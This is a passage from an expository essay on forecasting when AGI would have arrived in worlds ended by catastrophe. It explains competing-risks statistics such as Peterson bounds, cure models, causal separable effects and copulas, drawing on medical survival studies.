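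They then added one assumption. Between 1970 and a later year, everyone's latent time until death from cancer was multiplied by a single number, and everyone's latent time until death from cardiovascular disease by another. They assumed nothing about how the two times were linked, though they did assume that all other causes of death were independent of both. For each pair of multipliers, a computer searched for a joint distribution of the two latent times that would reproduce the deaths in 1970 and also, after the stretching, the deaths in the later year. The bounds consist of the pairs that came closest. In their 2004 working paper, Honoré and Lleras-Muney report these increases in the time until death from cancer between 1970 and 2000:

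| Group | Assuming independence | Allowing any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6% | 13% to 15% |
| White women | 9% | 20% to 21% |
| Black men | 0% to 3% | 7% |
| Black women | 0% to 3% | 16% |

They warn that the results for black Americans are less reliable, partly because of errors in recorded ages. For lung cancer alone, assuming independence changed the direction of the trend. White men appeared to be dying of it 3% sooner in 2000 than in 1970 if the risks were assumed to be independent, but 18% later if any dependence was allowed.

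These ranges are narrow because of the single multiplier. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney kept it for cancer but dropped it for cardiovascular disease, the range for white men widened from 13–15% to anything between a 35% fall and a 112% rise. Of the twelve ranges they calculated this way, eleven included the possibility of no change.

The narrow ranges are also doubtful. If the model were right, a range that allowed any dependence would include the estimate under independence, but for white men that estimate is 6%, well outside 13% to 15%. The supplement to the 2006 paper helps explain why. When Honoré and Lleras-Muney started from age 40 instead of 45, they got the same range for white men, but even the best pair of multipliers left about 0.037 of the probability unmatched, while sampling error would account for about 0.001. The multipliers therefore did not quite fit the data, and the range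 was narrow partly because it came from the closest of several imperfect fits. A version with separate multipliers before and after age 60 fitted far better and put the gain for white men at 22% to 27% before 60 and 1% to 9% after. The evidence for some progress against cancer held up, but 13% to 15% is too precise.

The supplement also estimates how many people would survive if one danger disappeared, a question much like the one about AGI. In 2000, 75.6% of white men who reached 45 lived past 75. Without cancer, the estimate is between 78.5% and 84.8%. Without cardiovascular disease, which killed more than twice as many of them, it is between 75.6% and 91.9%. So even with the help of the multipliers, the number of additional men who would have lived past 75 without the biggest killer could be anywhere from almost none to about one in six.

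Newer methods look for patterns across people instead of across years. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) assumes a formula that links a person's characteristics, such as age, to the latent probability of an event by a chosen date. It keeps every version of the formula whose predictions stay within Peterson's bounds for all kinds of people at once. If the bounds are 20% to 30% for one group and 40% to 55% for another, the event is more likely in the second group whatever the dependence. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) reports that bounds of this type often show whether a characteristic raises or lowers the risk, even when the size of the effect is unclear. The same approach can bound the score of a forecast, as in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction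 Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026).

All of these studies get their precision by comparing many people, and most also need a formula that holds across the groups they compare. The archivist could do something similar by sorting worlds into types. Forecasters have only one world, so they cannot use these methods directly.

### When the range is narrow enough to ignore

The width of Peterson's range is the probability that a catastrophe comes first by the date in question, so the range is narrow when catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose AGI still arrives at a rate of 2% a year, but a final catastrophe at only 0.1%. The range is then 1.6 points wide after 20 years, and after 50 years AGI would have arrived in between 61.9% and 65.0% of worlds. Few forecasters could defend their figures to within three points, so someone who thinks catastrophe this unlikely can reasonably ignore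 the problem when forecasting the next few decades.

The range is harder to ignore if AGI is slow to arrive, because catastrophes then have more time to come first. If AGI and catastrophe each have a rate of 0.1% a year, the chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years is between 4.8% and 9.5%. That range is narrow in percentage points, although the top is twice the bottom. After 500 years, it is 31.6% to 63.2%, and after 1,000 years, 43.2% to 86.5%. It keeps widening toward 50% to 100%. The range matters little to a forecaster who expects AGI within decades and thinks catastrophe unlikely. But if AGI would take many centuries, a catastrophe could easily come first even at 0.1% a year, and the record would then leave the chance that AGI would have arrived uncertain by a factor of two.

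## Telling "AGI is impossible" from "AGI was preempted"

The ranges above concern when AGI would have arrived, but in a world that a catastrophe ended, AGI might never have arrived even without the catastrophe. The archivist's file has the same entry for such a world as for one where AGI was preempted, so the file is consistent with any split of the catastrophe-first worlds between the two.

### Three models with the same record

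Any model of the latent dates must reproduce the running example's rates of 2% a year for AGI and 1% for catastrophe. The modeler can then choose any later AGI date, including never, for the worlds where a catastrophe came first.

In the independence model, AGI would still have had a 2% chance of arriving each year after the date of the catastrophe, so it would always have arrived eventually. In the impossibility model, A is infinite whenever a catastrophe comes first, so AGI would never have arrived. In the near-miss model, AGI was always exactly one year away when the catastrophe struck.

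All three models give a 0.54% chance that a catastrophe comes first, between years 20 and 21, and they also give the same probability as each other for every other entry the file could contain.

| | Independence | Impossibility | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event by year 50 | 22.3% | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| AGI came first by year 50 | 51.8% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Catastrophe came first by year 50 | 25.9% | 25.9% | 25.9% |
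| AGI would have arrived by year 50 without a catastrophe | 63.2% | 51.8% | 77.5% |
| Share of catastrophe-first worlds where AGI was impossible | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Share of all worlds, over unlimited time, where AGI was impossible | 0% | 33.3% | 0% |

The share of catastrophe-first worlds where AGI was impossible can also be anything from 0% to 100% without changing the observed record. To get 30%, for example, we can modify the near-miss model by tossing a biased coin at each catastrophe, so that A is infinite in 30% of these worlds and one year after the catastrophe in the rest. The record ends at the catastrophe, so the coin toss cannot affect it.

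The share of all worlds where AGI was impossible does have a ceiling. If the two rates stay constant forever, AGI eventually comes first in two thirds of worlds, so it was impossible in at most one third. If the file stopped at year 50, AGI might also be impossible in the 22.3% of worlds still running, so the share could be anywhere from 0% to 48.2%.

Few people would believe either the impossibility model or the near-miss model as it stands, but mixtures of the two are less strange and fit observed history just as well.

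### Prior weights on the three models

A Bayesian forecaster can average over the models instead of picking one. For example, a forecaster who finds independence the most plausible could put 50% on the independence model, 20% on impossibility and 30% on near-miss. The chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years without a catastrophe is then 65%, the weighted average of the three figures in the table. This forecast is coherent, but no record favours any of the three models, so the weights will still be 50, 20 and 30 after the forecaster has read the whole file.

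Bayesian statisticians have studied this situation for decades. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian analysis is always possible if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one, but that for some quantities the distribution after seeing the data is identical to the one before. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), many data analysts overlook this problem and report intervals for quantities that their data cannot identify. A forecaster could make the same mistake with the chance that AGI was impossible, and a narrow interval would then reflect only a confident prior.

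The data can still teach a forecaster something about impossibility. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, separates the unknowns into a part that determines the distribution of the data and a part that does not affect it. For AGI, the two observed rates belong to the first part. The second part is q, the share of catastrophe-first worlds where AGI was impossible. The probability that AGI is impossible, over unlimited time, is then

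P(A = ∞) = q × λ_C / (λ_A + λ_C)

The file fixes the fraction on the right at one third but does not constrain q. Someone who starts with every value of q equally likely, whatever the rates, ends up with a probability of impossibility spread evenly between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. More records will not narrow that range. In the words of *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data serve "only to locate an identifiable region", and the prior determines the rest.

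The shape of that spread can be informative. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, tested this on two medical problems, assuming unlimited data. The Bayesian spread typically placed about 12% more probability density on the true value than a flat spread over the same range in one problem, and about 21% more in the other. However, the simulations drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used. The gain therefore depends on having a good prior, and nobody can check a prior on q against the worlds that catastrophes ended.

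Sometimes the data do change the weights on the models, which can be misleading. Gustafson's 2020 paper uses a study that took blood from 787 people to estimate how common HIV was. There were 699 negative results, 52 positive and 36 missing. The data cannot show whether the people with missing results were like the others. Gustafson gave equal weight to a model in which they were and a model in which any proportion of the missing results could be positive. The data were 3.7 times as probable under the first model, which raised its weight to 79%.

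This apparent evidence for an assumption that no data can test came from what each model's prior implied about how many results would go missing. The unrestricted model's prior made a share near half the most likely, while the other prior made all shares equally likely. Only about 5% went missing, which was less surprising under the second prior. The comparison did not depend on whether the missing people resembled the rest.

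The same could happen with AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the share of worlds ending in catastrophe is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100% if the independence model is right, but anything from 0% to 50% if the near-miss model is right. When the file shows that the share is one third, the forecaster's odds on the near-miss model double, because that value was twice as probable under it. This is correct reasoning given the forecaster's opinions, but a forecaster with the same expectations under both models would see no change in the odds. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows more generally that data can inform an unidentified quantity when the prior ties it to the identified ones, and here that tie has to come from the forecaster.

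### The wait and the catastrophe as evidence

So far, the forecaster has had a complete file and no fixed view of how the two dates relate. Someone willing to assume more can learn about impossibility from a single world. Suppose the prior probability that AGI is impossible is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Where AGI is possible, let it arrive at 2% a year, whatever the catastrophe date. It then has a 50% chance of arriving within the first 35 years. No AGI comes, and in year 35 a final catastrophe strikes. (The overall rate of arrival among running worlds is no longer a constant 2%, since some of them can never have AGI, so this is a different case from the running example.)

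Thirty-five years without AGI were certain if AGI was impossible and 50% likely if it was possible. Those years therefore double the odds that AGI is impossible from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of 18%. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe was the same in both cases until the catastrophe happened, the catastrophe then multiplies these odds by the yearly chance at that date if AGI is impossible, divided by the yearly chance if it is possible.

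| Catastrophe rate in year 35 | Odds after the wait | Odds after the catastrophe | Probability that AGI was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same either way | 2 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Twice as high where AGI is impossible | 2 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Twice as high where AGI is possible | 2 to 9 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

If catastrophes are equally likely whether or not AGI is possible, the catastrophe is no evidence either way, and the 18% comes entirely from the wait. If they are twice as likely where AGI is possible, perhaps because rivals fight over it, the catastrophe exactly cancels the evidence from the wait. The ratio of these rates is an assumption about how the dates of AGI and the catastrophe are linked, and Tsiatis's theorem shows that it cannot be estimated from the file.

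The figures would be closer together if the rates had differed for the whole 35 years. If catastrophes struck at 2% a year where AGI is impossible and 1% where it is possible, more of the worlds where AGI is impossible would have been lost before year 35. Reaching that year would then be evidence that AGI is possible, and the final probability of impossibility would be 24% instead of 31%. With the rates swapped, it would be 14% instead of 10%.

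Even a long wait is evidence that AGI is impossible only if the forecaster makes certain assumptions about the worlds where it is possible. The impossibility model, for example, is equivalent to saying that AGI is impossible in one third of worlds, where catastrophes happen at 3% a year, and possible in the other two thirds, where AGI arrives at 3% a year and no catastrophe ever comes first. The wait ends at the same rate in both kinds of world, so its length is not evidence for either, and the probability that AGI is impossible stays at one third for as long as the wait lasts. A catastrophe would then raise it to 100%.

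Waiting for a bus that may not be running poses a similar problem. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, imagine tourists waiting late at night in a city where 60% of routes still run. Buses on those routes come every half hour, and the tourists have no timetable, so if their route is running, a bus is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. After 5 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come by midnight has fallen from 60% to 56%. After 15 minutes it is 43%, and after 25 minutes 20%. Over the same 25 minutes, the chance of a bus in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 20%, since fewer intervals remain.

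If the police closed the street after 15 minutes, the tourists would have no reason to change the 43%, unless they thought the police were more or less likely to close streets where night buses run. The short-term chance of a bus rises as they wait because a running bus must come by midnight. AGI need not have such a deadline. If AGI, where possible, has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, the forecaster's estimate of the chance that it arrives in the next year falls from 1.8% at the start to 1.6% after 35 years without it.

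### Cure models and long follow-up

Cure models, which medical statisticians use to tell "never" from "not yet", treat a group of cancer patients, for example, as a mixture. A fraction p are cured and will never relapse, and the others are susceptible, with a probability S₀(t) of not having relapsed by time t. The share of all patients who have not relapsed is

S(t) = p + (1 − p) S₀(t)

As time passes, S₀(t) falls to zero and the curve flattens at p. Statisticians therefore look for a plateau and take its height as the cured fraction.

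This works only if the study lasts long enough. When a patient leaves a study without having relapsed, the data cannot show whether that patient was cured, as Yuen and Musta (2024) note in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*. If the study ends too early, patients who would have relapsed later look cured, and the estimate of p is too high. Traditionally, a study must outlast the latest possible relapse. Yuen and Musta think this is hardly ever realistic, since relapses after 10 or 20 years are rare but do happen. They propose requiring only that no more than a small share of relapses, such as 1%, would come after the study ends.

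If AGI arrives at a rate of 2% a year wherever it is possible, meeting that condition would take 230 years. A forecaster who started with a 10% probability that AGI was impossible, and then saw 230 years pass without it, should raise that probability to 92%, assuming catastrophes are equally likely either way. But if catastrophes occur at a rate of 1% a year, one would cut off observation before then in nine in ten of the worlds where AGI is impossible.

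The archivist has enough worlds to find some that lasted 230 years, or 2,300. But standard cure models, including Yuen and Musta's, assume that leaving the study is independent of the date of relapse. In the running example, AGI keeps arriving at 2% a year among surviving worlds, so there is no plateau above zero. A standard cure model applied to the file would therefore imply that AGI was possible everywhere, while the impossibility model fits the same file with AGI impossible in a third of worlds. A standard cure model can also wrongly imply that AGI was impossible in some worlds, as in the earlier example where AGI stopped arriving after year 50.

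Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, argue that medical researchers should rarely use these models. They simulated 5,000 patients, none of whom were cured, and made the relapse rate rise and fall in waves. They followed each patient for two to three years, ending in a trough, and the curve levelled off at 55% to 60%. The standard tests indicated a genuine plateau and sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated the cured fraction at 56% in one group and 54% in the other. When they followed the same patients for six to seven years, the study ended in the next trough, and the plateau was at about 25%. They admit that the curve looks contrived, but a long lull in AI research followed by a new burst of progress could produce a similar pattern.

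Putter and Andersen also give an example that resembles the choice between impossible and preempted. Among 1,406 patients with acute myeloid leukemia who had received bone marrow transplants, 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. A cure model that treated those deaths as ordinary departures from the study estimated the chance of cure at 87% for patients over 30 and 84% for younger ones. The difference was within the margin of error, but if anything it suggested that older patients were cured more often. But older patients also died without relapsing at about twice the rate of younger ones. Putter and Andersen conclude that older patients tend to die in remission and are not especially likely to be cured.

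They recommend estimating the cumulative incidence of relapse and of death, which the data do identify, instead of asking what would happen as time goes to infinity. This is sensible for a doctor, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether AGI was possible in a world that ended. The leukemia data also can't show how many of the 343 patients who died would have relapsed had they lived.

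Some statisticians try to estimate the cured fraction and the dependence together. Delhelle and Van Keilegom (2024), in *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models*, find this harder than estimating either alone, because few relapses could mean that many patients are cured or that the patients closest to relapse tend to leave the study. They prove that the data can still distinguish these explanations if the dates and the dependence follow formulas of certain known types and no relapse can happen after some cutoff. Anyone still followed after the cutoff must be cured, so the pattern of later departures gives information about the cured fraction and the dependence. Delhelle, El Ghouch and Van Keilegom (2026), in *Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates*, do without the cutoff for some formulas by using differences between patients, such as age.

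This doesn't contradict Tsiatis, because the formulas add information. They generally spread probability over many possible AGI dates after any catastrophe. The impossibility model allows no such date and the near-miss model allows only one, so someone who adopts the formulas has ruled out both models before looking at any data. A forecaster would have to justify the formulas for worlds nobody has observed. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* covers a model by Basu and Tiwari that comes closer to the odds calculation above, because it lets the death rate from other causes differ between cured and uncured patients.

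### Three meanings of "never"

An infinite A could mean at least three things. AGI might be physically impossible, meaning that people could never build a machine that does all the intellectual work they can do. It might be physically possible but never affordable. Or people might never seriously try to build it, perhaps because of a permanent ban or a lack of interest. Since people are already trying, the third case can now only mean that they give up for good before they succeed.

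Physical impossibility differs from the other two because it would apply to every world with the same laws of nature. If all the worlds in the archivist's file share those laws, a single entry reading "AGI" shows that AGI is physically possible in all of them. In the running example, AGI comes first in two thirds of worlds, so in the impossibility model the remaining third must be worlds that could never afford AGI or never carried the attempt through. A forecaster with only one unfinished world has no such entry, so the 10% can include doubt about whether AGI is physically possible, whatever the merits of the theoretical arguments that it is not.

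"Never affordable" depends on the definition of AGI. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) forecasts the arrival of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money than a human would cost. Suppose a world built a working AGI but could never run it as cheaply as it could hire people. Its record would be "AGI" under the definition used here and possibly "catastrophe" under Davidson's.

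The distinction also affects how much we can learn from a long wait for AGI. Davidson treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, where each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed. One version of the model gives some probability to AGI being impossible. According to the research group Epoch AI, Davidson counts trials in three ways: by calendar years, by each 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, and by each 1% increase in the total years of work by researchers. If people gave up on AI for a century, counting by calendar years would give a hundred failures and counting by researchers' work would give none. The count by researchers' work is the better guide to whether AGI is physically possible, since a century in which nobody tried is very little evidence about whether trying would have worked.

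When people do keep trying, the wait raises all three probabilities in the same proportion, so it is not evidence for one kind of "never" over another. Suppose the 10% prior consists of 2% for physically impossible, 5% for never affordable and 3% for given up for good. After the 35-year wait in the odds calculation, these become 3.6%, 9.1% and 5.5%. Prices and laws would be better evidence for distinguishing them.

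A catastrophe could help us tell them apart if its rate depends on the reason. People who don't know that AGI is physically impossible might still race to build it and go to war over it, so catastrophes could be as common in their world as in one where AGI is possible. People who had given up on AGI would not race to build it. If that halved the catastrophe rate in year 35, a catastrophe that year would lower the 5.5% to 2.8%.

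All three are also hard to tell apart from "very late". A ban might last a thousand years and then lapse, in which case A is finite and a catastrophe in year 200 preempted AGI. But with catastrophes at 1% a year, a world has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand years, so almost no such world would ever get its AGI. Putter and Andersen object to cure models partly because they consider it unnecessarily strong to assume that some patients will never relapse when every study is finite. They prefer to look for patients whose relapse rate is low. A forecaster could likewise ask whether AGI would have arrived within, say, a thousand years, instead of whether it would ever have arrived. The file gives only a range for that answer too. In the running example, the chance is anywhere from two thirds to almost 100%.

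## Whether "when AGI would have arrived" has a definite meaning

The latent arrival time may not be a definite date, although the sections above treat it as one that a catastrophe prevents us from observing. In 1978 the biostatistician Ross Prentice and several colleagues criticized latent failure times for lacking a physical interpretation, a separate problem from the non-identifiability that Tsiatis had proved three years earlier. They argued that the question of how often one cause of failure would occur in the absence of another is "not well posed until a mechanism for cause removal is specified". By the same reasoning, the question of when AGI would have arrived without the catastrophe has no answer until someone specifies what would have prevented the catastrophe.

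### Working only with what happens

Prentice and colleagues recommended building the analysis on cause-specific rates, which the record identifies. These rates are enough to study how a treatment changes each kind of failure. They also allow some study of how the kinds are related, such as whether the rate of one is higher when there are signs that another is near. An archivist who followed this advice would report that AGI arrives at 2% a year and catastrophe at 1%, might add whether AGI arrives at a higher rate after a nuclear crisis, and would make no claim about what might have happened later in worlds that ended.

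Many statisticians took the advice. The leading textbook, by Kalbfleisch and Prentice, aims to "avoid reference to hypothetical and unobserved times to failure", as quoted by Elwert in *Unobservable Quantities in Competing Risks*. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025), a review of models for patients who move between states of health, still starts from the rates and calls them the "fundamental building blocks".

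One can calculate many other quantities from the rates, but Andersen and Keiding (2012), in *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multistate models*, warn that some of them mean little in practice even when the mathematics is sound. They propose three rules for spotting these. Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, give them as "do not condition on future", "do not regard individuals at risk after they have died" and "stick to this world".

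In the running example, the question "how long does AGI take?" has three different answers. The median date is year 23 among worlds where AGI came first, but this conditions on the future, because nobody living in year 0 knows whether theirs is one of those worlds. The median is year 35 if the archivist treats worlds that a catastrophe ended as if AGI could still arrive there at 2% a year, but this counts dead worlds as still at risk of AGI and describes a place where catastrophes don't happen. AGI has arrived in half of all worlds by year 46, and only this figure satisfies all three rules.

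In medicine the difference can be large. Alligon and colleagues cite an analysis of patients who had received stem cell transplants. The estimated chance of relapse within five years was 51.5% when patients who died were counted as though they could still relapse, and 31.6% when the analysis allowed for the deaths.

The latent arrival time plainly breaks the rule to stick to this world. A blog post on an early version of Andersen and Keiding's paper, *Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (2010), sensibly adds that breaking the rules for mathematical convenience matters less than breaking them in the results. For instance, Tsiatis's independent model is a good way to calculate that AGI comes first within 50 years in 51.8% of worlds. The objection applies to reporting the model's other output, 63.2%, as a fact about AGI.

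### Why people ask anyway

Elwert finds the ban on unobservable quantities "needlessly restrictive" and points out that ordinary language is full of them, as in any sentence about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Cancer researchers use them routinely. *Cancer outcomes research* distinguishes the proportion of women who will be diagnosed with breast cancer before 75 in the real world from the proportion in a hypothetical world where no woman dies of anything else before then. For the colon cancer patients in *Marginal measures and causal effects using the relative survival framework*, the chance of dying of the cancer within five years was 44% in the real world and 46% in the hypothetical one. The two are close because only 11% of the patients died of something else.

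The question also matters in practice, because a government that might avert a war would want to know how long it would then have to prepare for AGI.

Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002), in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*, call the removal question "interesting" but stress that any answer rests on unverifiable assumptions. They do allow hypothetical calculations that change one rate and hold the others fixed, such as life expectancy if deaths from heart disease between ages 40 and 60 were half as common. In the running example, halving the catastrophe rate raises the chance that AGI comes first within 50 years from 51.8% to 57.1%, provided that whatever halves it does not change AGI's 2% rate.

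Prentice and colleagues also allowed such questions, and thought sensible extrapolation was sometimes possible once someone had specified how the cause would be removed. Bernoulli's way of removing smallpox was inoculation, which itself killed some children, so a France that inoculated everyone would have differed from one that had never had smallpox.

### Naming the intervention

Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under different actions, have made this requirement precise. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the risk of an event "without elimination of competing events", which is the cumulative incidence, from the risk "under elimination", which corresponds to the latent distribution. A treatment's total effect is the change it makes to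 the risk without elimination, and its direct effect is the change it makes to the risk under elimination.

The total effect can be misleading. Young and colleagues imagine that estrogen therapy instantly killed every prostate cancer patient through heart disease. None of them would then die of prostate cancer, so the therapy would appear to protect against it. A policy that reliably started a nuclear war would "reduce" the chance of AGI in the same way. The direct effect avoids this problem, but it has a definite meaning only if there is a definite intervention that eliminates the competing event.

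Young and colleagues work through a trial in which 125 men received high-dose estrogen and 127 a placebo. Of the men on estrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. On placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. The total effect of estrogen was to lower the five-year risk of dying of prostate cancer by about a quarter. The estimated direct effect was a reduction of only 2% to 9%, depending on the method, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit came from men dying of something else first. The margins of error were wide enough that estrogen may have had no effect on either measure. Young and colleagues also doubt what the direct effect means here, since nobody can eliminate all other causes of death and so no study could confirm it.

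Even for one person and one cause of death, how long the person would otherwise have lived depends on how that cause is prevented. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) considers how many more years a smoker would have lived if lung cancer had not been the cause of death. Never smoking would also have lowered the risk of heart disease, whereas curing the cancer with chemotherapy would have left the other damage from smoking.

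### Three ways to avoid a war

Suppose that every final catastrophe in the running example is a great-power war, and that something prevents all such wars for as long as it takes to build AGI.

The rivals could avoid war by luck. Whenever war is about to break out, a launch order fails to get through or an officer correctly doubts an alarm, and the rivals keep competing and paying for AI research.

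It could be a treaty in which the rivals agree to limit their weapons and, because each fears the other's AI, to limit the computing power anyone may use to train AI.

Or it could be a stronger defence. Each side builds systems that make an attack hopeless, and because these systems depend on advanced AI, governments spend heavily on AI research.

For illustration, let luck leave AGI's rate at 2% a year, the treaty halve it and the defence effort double it.

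| What prevents war | AGI's rate | Chance of AGI within 50 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 2% a year | 63.2% | 35 years |
| A treaty that also slows AI | 1% a year | 39.3% | 69 years |
| A stronger defence | 4% a year | 86.5% | 17 years |

Each row describes a future without a final catastrophe, and the longest median wait for AGI is four times the shortest. A forecaster who says that AGI "would have arrived" in about 35 years is assuming, without saying so, that the catastrophe was avoided by luck.

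Two of these answers fall outside Peterson's range for year 50, which ran from 51.8% to 77.7%. The range assumes that worlds where AGI came first would have reached it on the same date if the catastrophe had been prevented. Luck doesn't change those dates. A treaty slows AI in every world that signs it, including those that would never have had a war, so the chance of AGI can fall below the 51.8% of worlds that reached it without a treaty. A defence program can push the chance above 77.7% because it speeds up AI in those worlds too.

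Avoiding the catastrophe by luck is closest to the definition of the latent date used so far, because it changes nothing before the moment of catastrophe, but we still have to specify the lucky event. If it is an accident minutes before the missiles launch, the rivals are still in a crisis and may be racing to build AGI. If it is a different leader winning an election ten years earlier, the crisis and the race may never develop. A narrow escape could also frighten the rivals into signing the treaty.

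The choice affects whether AGI counts as impossible or preempted. If the treaty banned AI research forever and everyone obeyed, AGI would never arrive, and its latent date would be infinite. With luck, the same world might have had AGI five years later.

### Splitting a treaty in two

We can ask about the effects of a treaty without imagining a world free of catastrophes. *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach with medical treatments, splitting a treatment into components that work through different pathways. Estrogen is thought to reduce deaths from prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone, and to increase deaths from heart disease by promoting blood clotting. Castration suppresses testosterone without the extra clotting. A drug that combined estrogen with testosterone might cause the clotting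 without the suppression. Researchers could in principle run a trial with four groups, in which men received both components, either one alone, or neither.

The treaty's weapons limits affect the rate of war, and its computing limits affect the rate for AI. If each halves the rate it affects, the cumulative incidence formula gives the following.

| Version of the treaty | AGI's rate | Catastrophe's rate | AGI comes first by year 50 |
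|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2% | 1% | 51.8% |
| Weapons limits only | 2% | 0.5% | 57.1% |
| Computing limits only | 1% | 1% | 31.6% |
| Both | 1% | 0.5% | 35.2% |

The full treaty lowers the chance that AGI comes first within 50 years by 16.6 points. The weapons limits raise it by 5.3 points, because more worlds survive long enough to build AGI, and adding the computing limits then lowers it by 21.9 points. Every row describes something governments could do, but none gives a latent date, because war is still possible in all four.

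Even when these quantities are clearly defined, the data may not be enough to estimate them. If the archivist's worlds had signed either the whole treaty or nothing, the two middle rows would be missing. To fill them in, the archivist would have to assume that, among running worlds with the same records, the weapons limits do not change AGI's rate and the computing limits do not change the catastrophe rate. Stensrud and colleagues note that an unmeasured common cause of both events breaks this assumption. Smoking might be such a cause in the estrogen trial, and recklessness could be one here. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the method to treatments whose components affect such common causes.

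Some treatments also have effects that are hard to separate. Statins lower cholesterol, which may reduce both dementia and deaths. To separate these two effects, Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. If the powers would go to war over AGI, computing limits might prevent the war by slowing AGI, and separating those effects would require a similarly elaborate hypothetical.

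### What a forecaster must specify

The question "when would AGI have arrived?" has an answer only if the forecaster says which catastrophes to remove, what prevents them, when history starts to differ and how long the protection lasts. For example, a forecaster could ask, "From 2030 on, every order to launch nuclear weapons fails for technical reasons, and governments otherwise behave as they would have. When does AGI arrive?" This scenario is odd but definite, at least for nuclear war. If a survey only tells experts to assume no catastrophe, each expert has to pick a mechanism, so two who agree completely about AI could give different dates.

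The length of the protection matters because some scenarios have no real examples to learn from. Young and colleagues discuss studies of infections that patients catch in hospital, where going home is the competing event. Doctors can keep some patients in for longer, but no hospital keeps everyone, so there would be no data on fully recovered patients who stay. Likewise, if worlds on the brink of war face a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per year for a final catastrophe, only about one in 150 lasts 50 years without one. The archivist could find some of these worlds, but a forecaster cannot observe what they do with the extra decades.

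Whether the question has a definite meaning is a separate problem from identifiability, and Young and colleagues give each its own condition. "Consistency" requires a well-defined intervention. "Exchangeability" requires that, among worlds alike in everything on record, the timing of catastrophes has no link with when AGI would have arrived. A forecaster can meet either condition and fail the other. In the scenario of failed launch orders, if nuclear war is the only catastrophe, the question has a definite answer, but the record still leaves the whole of Peterson's range open. If somebody proved the dates of catastrophe and AGI independent but did not say what prevents the wars, the calculation would give 63.2%, which is far too high if the treaty prevents them and far too low if the defence program does.

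The café's owner knows how the $9 is divided between coffee and cake, although the receipts don't show it. But without knowing why the café had stopped selling cake, even the owner couldn't say what coffee would cost. The baker might have quit, or customers might have lost their taste for sugar.

Specifying the mechanism also makes an experiment conceivable, because an archivist with the power to interfere would then know what to sabotage. The archivist could sabotage the launch systems in a random half of the worlds and record when AGI arrived in them. Tsiatis's theorem would not prevent this, because it concerns records of worlds left alone.

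## Assumptions about dependence that yield a single answer

A forecaster cannot run an experiment that prevents the catastrophe in a random half of worlds. To get a single distribution for the latent AGI date from observational data, the forecaster has to assume something about how that date and the catastrophe date are related. Statisticians have proposed several such assumptions. This section compares them supposing that luck prevents the catastrophe, so that the latent date means the same thing under each.

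The simplest assumption is that the arrival times of AGI and catastrophe are independent. In the running example, this gives a 63.2% chance that AGI would have arrived within 50 years without a catastrophe. Almost no record can refute the assumption. It implies that a world destroyed in year 20 was, on average, no nearer to AGI than worlds where neither event had happened by then.

### Copulas

A copula is a function that describes the dependence between two quantities separately from their individual distributions. For the two dates, it takes the chance that AGI would come after year x and the chance that a catastrophe would come after year y, and returns the chance of both:

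P(A > x and C > y) = K(P(A > x), P(C > y))

Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that any two dates with continuous distributions have exactly one copula, the function K that combines their separate chances into a joint chance. If the dates are independent, K multiplies the two chances. For example, if AGI would come after year x in 40% of worlds and a catastrophe after year y in 50%, both hold in 20% of worlds. With the strongest possible positive link, both would hold in 40%, because every world with AGI after x would also have a catastrophe after y. With the strongest possible negative link, both would hold in none.

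Assuming independence therefore means assuming one particular copula, and other copulas work just as well for finding the latent distributions. The general result dates from 1995. As Zheng and Klein (1996) put it in *Identifiability and Estimation of Marginal Survival Functions for Dependent Competing Risks*, if we know the copula, the data are "sufficient to identify the marginal survival function", called the latent survival function here.

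Assuming a particular copula yields a single answer because the copula determines how many AGI arrivals the catastrophes have hidden. Around year 50 of the running example, AGI comes first in 0.45% of worlds per year. Under independence, 60.7% of the worlds whose AGI date falls around year 50 have escaped catastrophe until then, so the latent arrivals, which include the hidden ones, must amount to 0.45% / 0.607, or 0.74% of worlds per year. Under a copula with a positive link, fewer of these worlds would have escaped, so the same recorded arrivals would imply more latent ones. The calculation starts today, when neither event has happened in any world, and moves forward in small steps. Each step uses the recorded arrivals of both events to update both latent distributions, and the copula then gives the share of escaped worlds for the next step.

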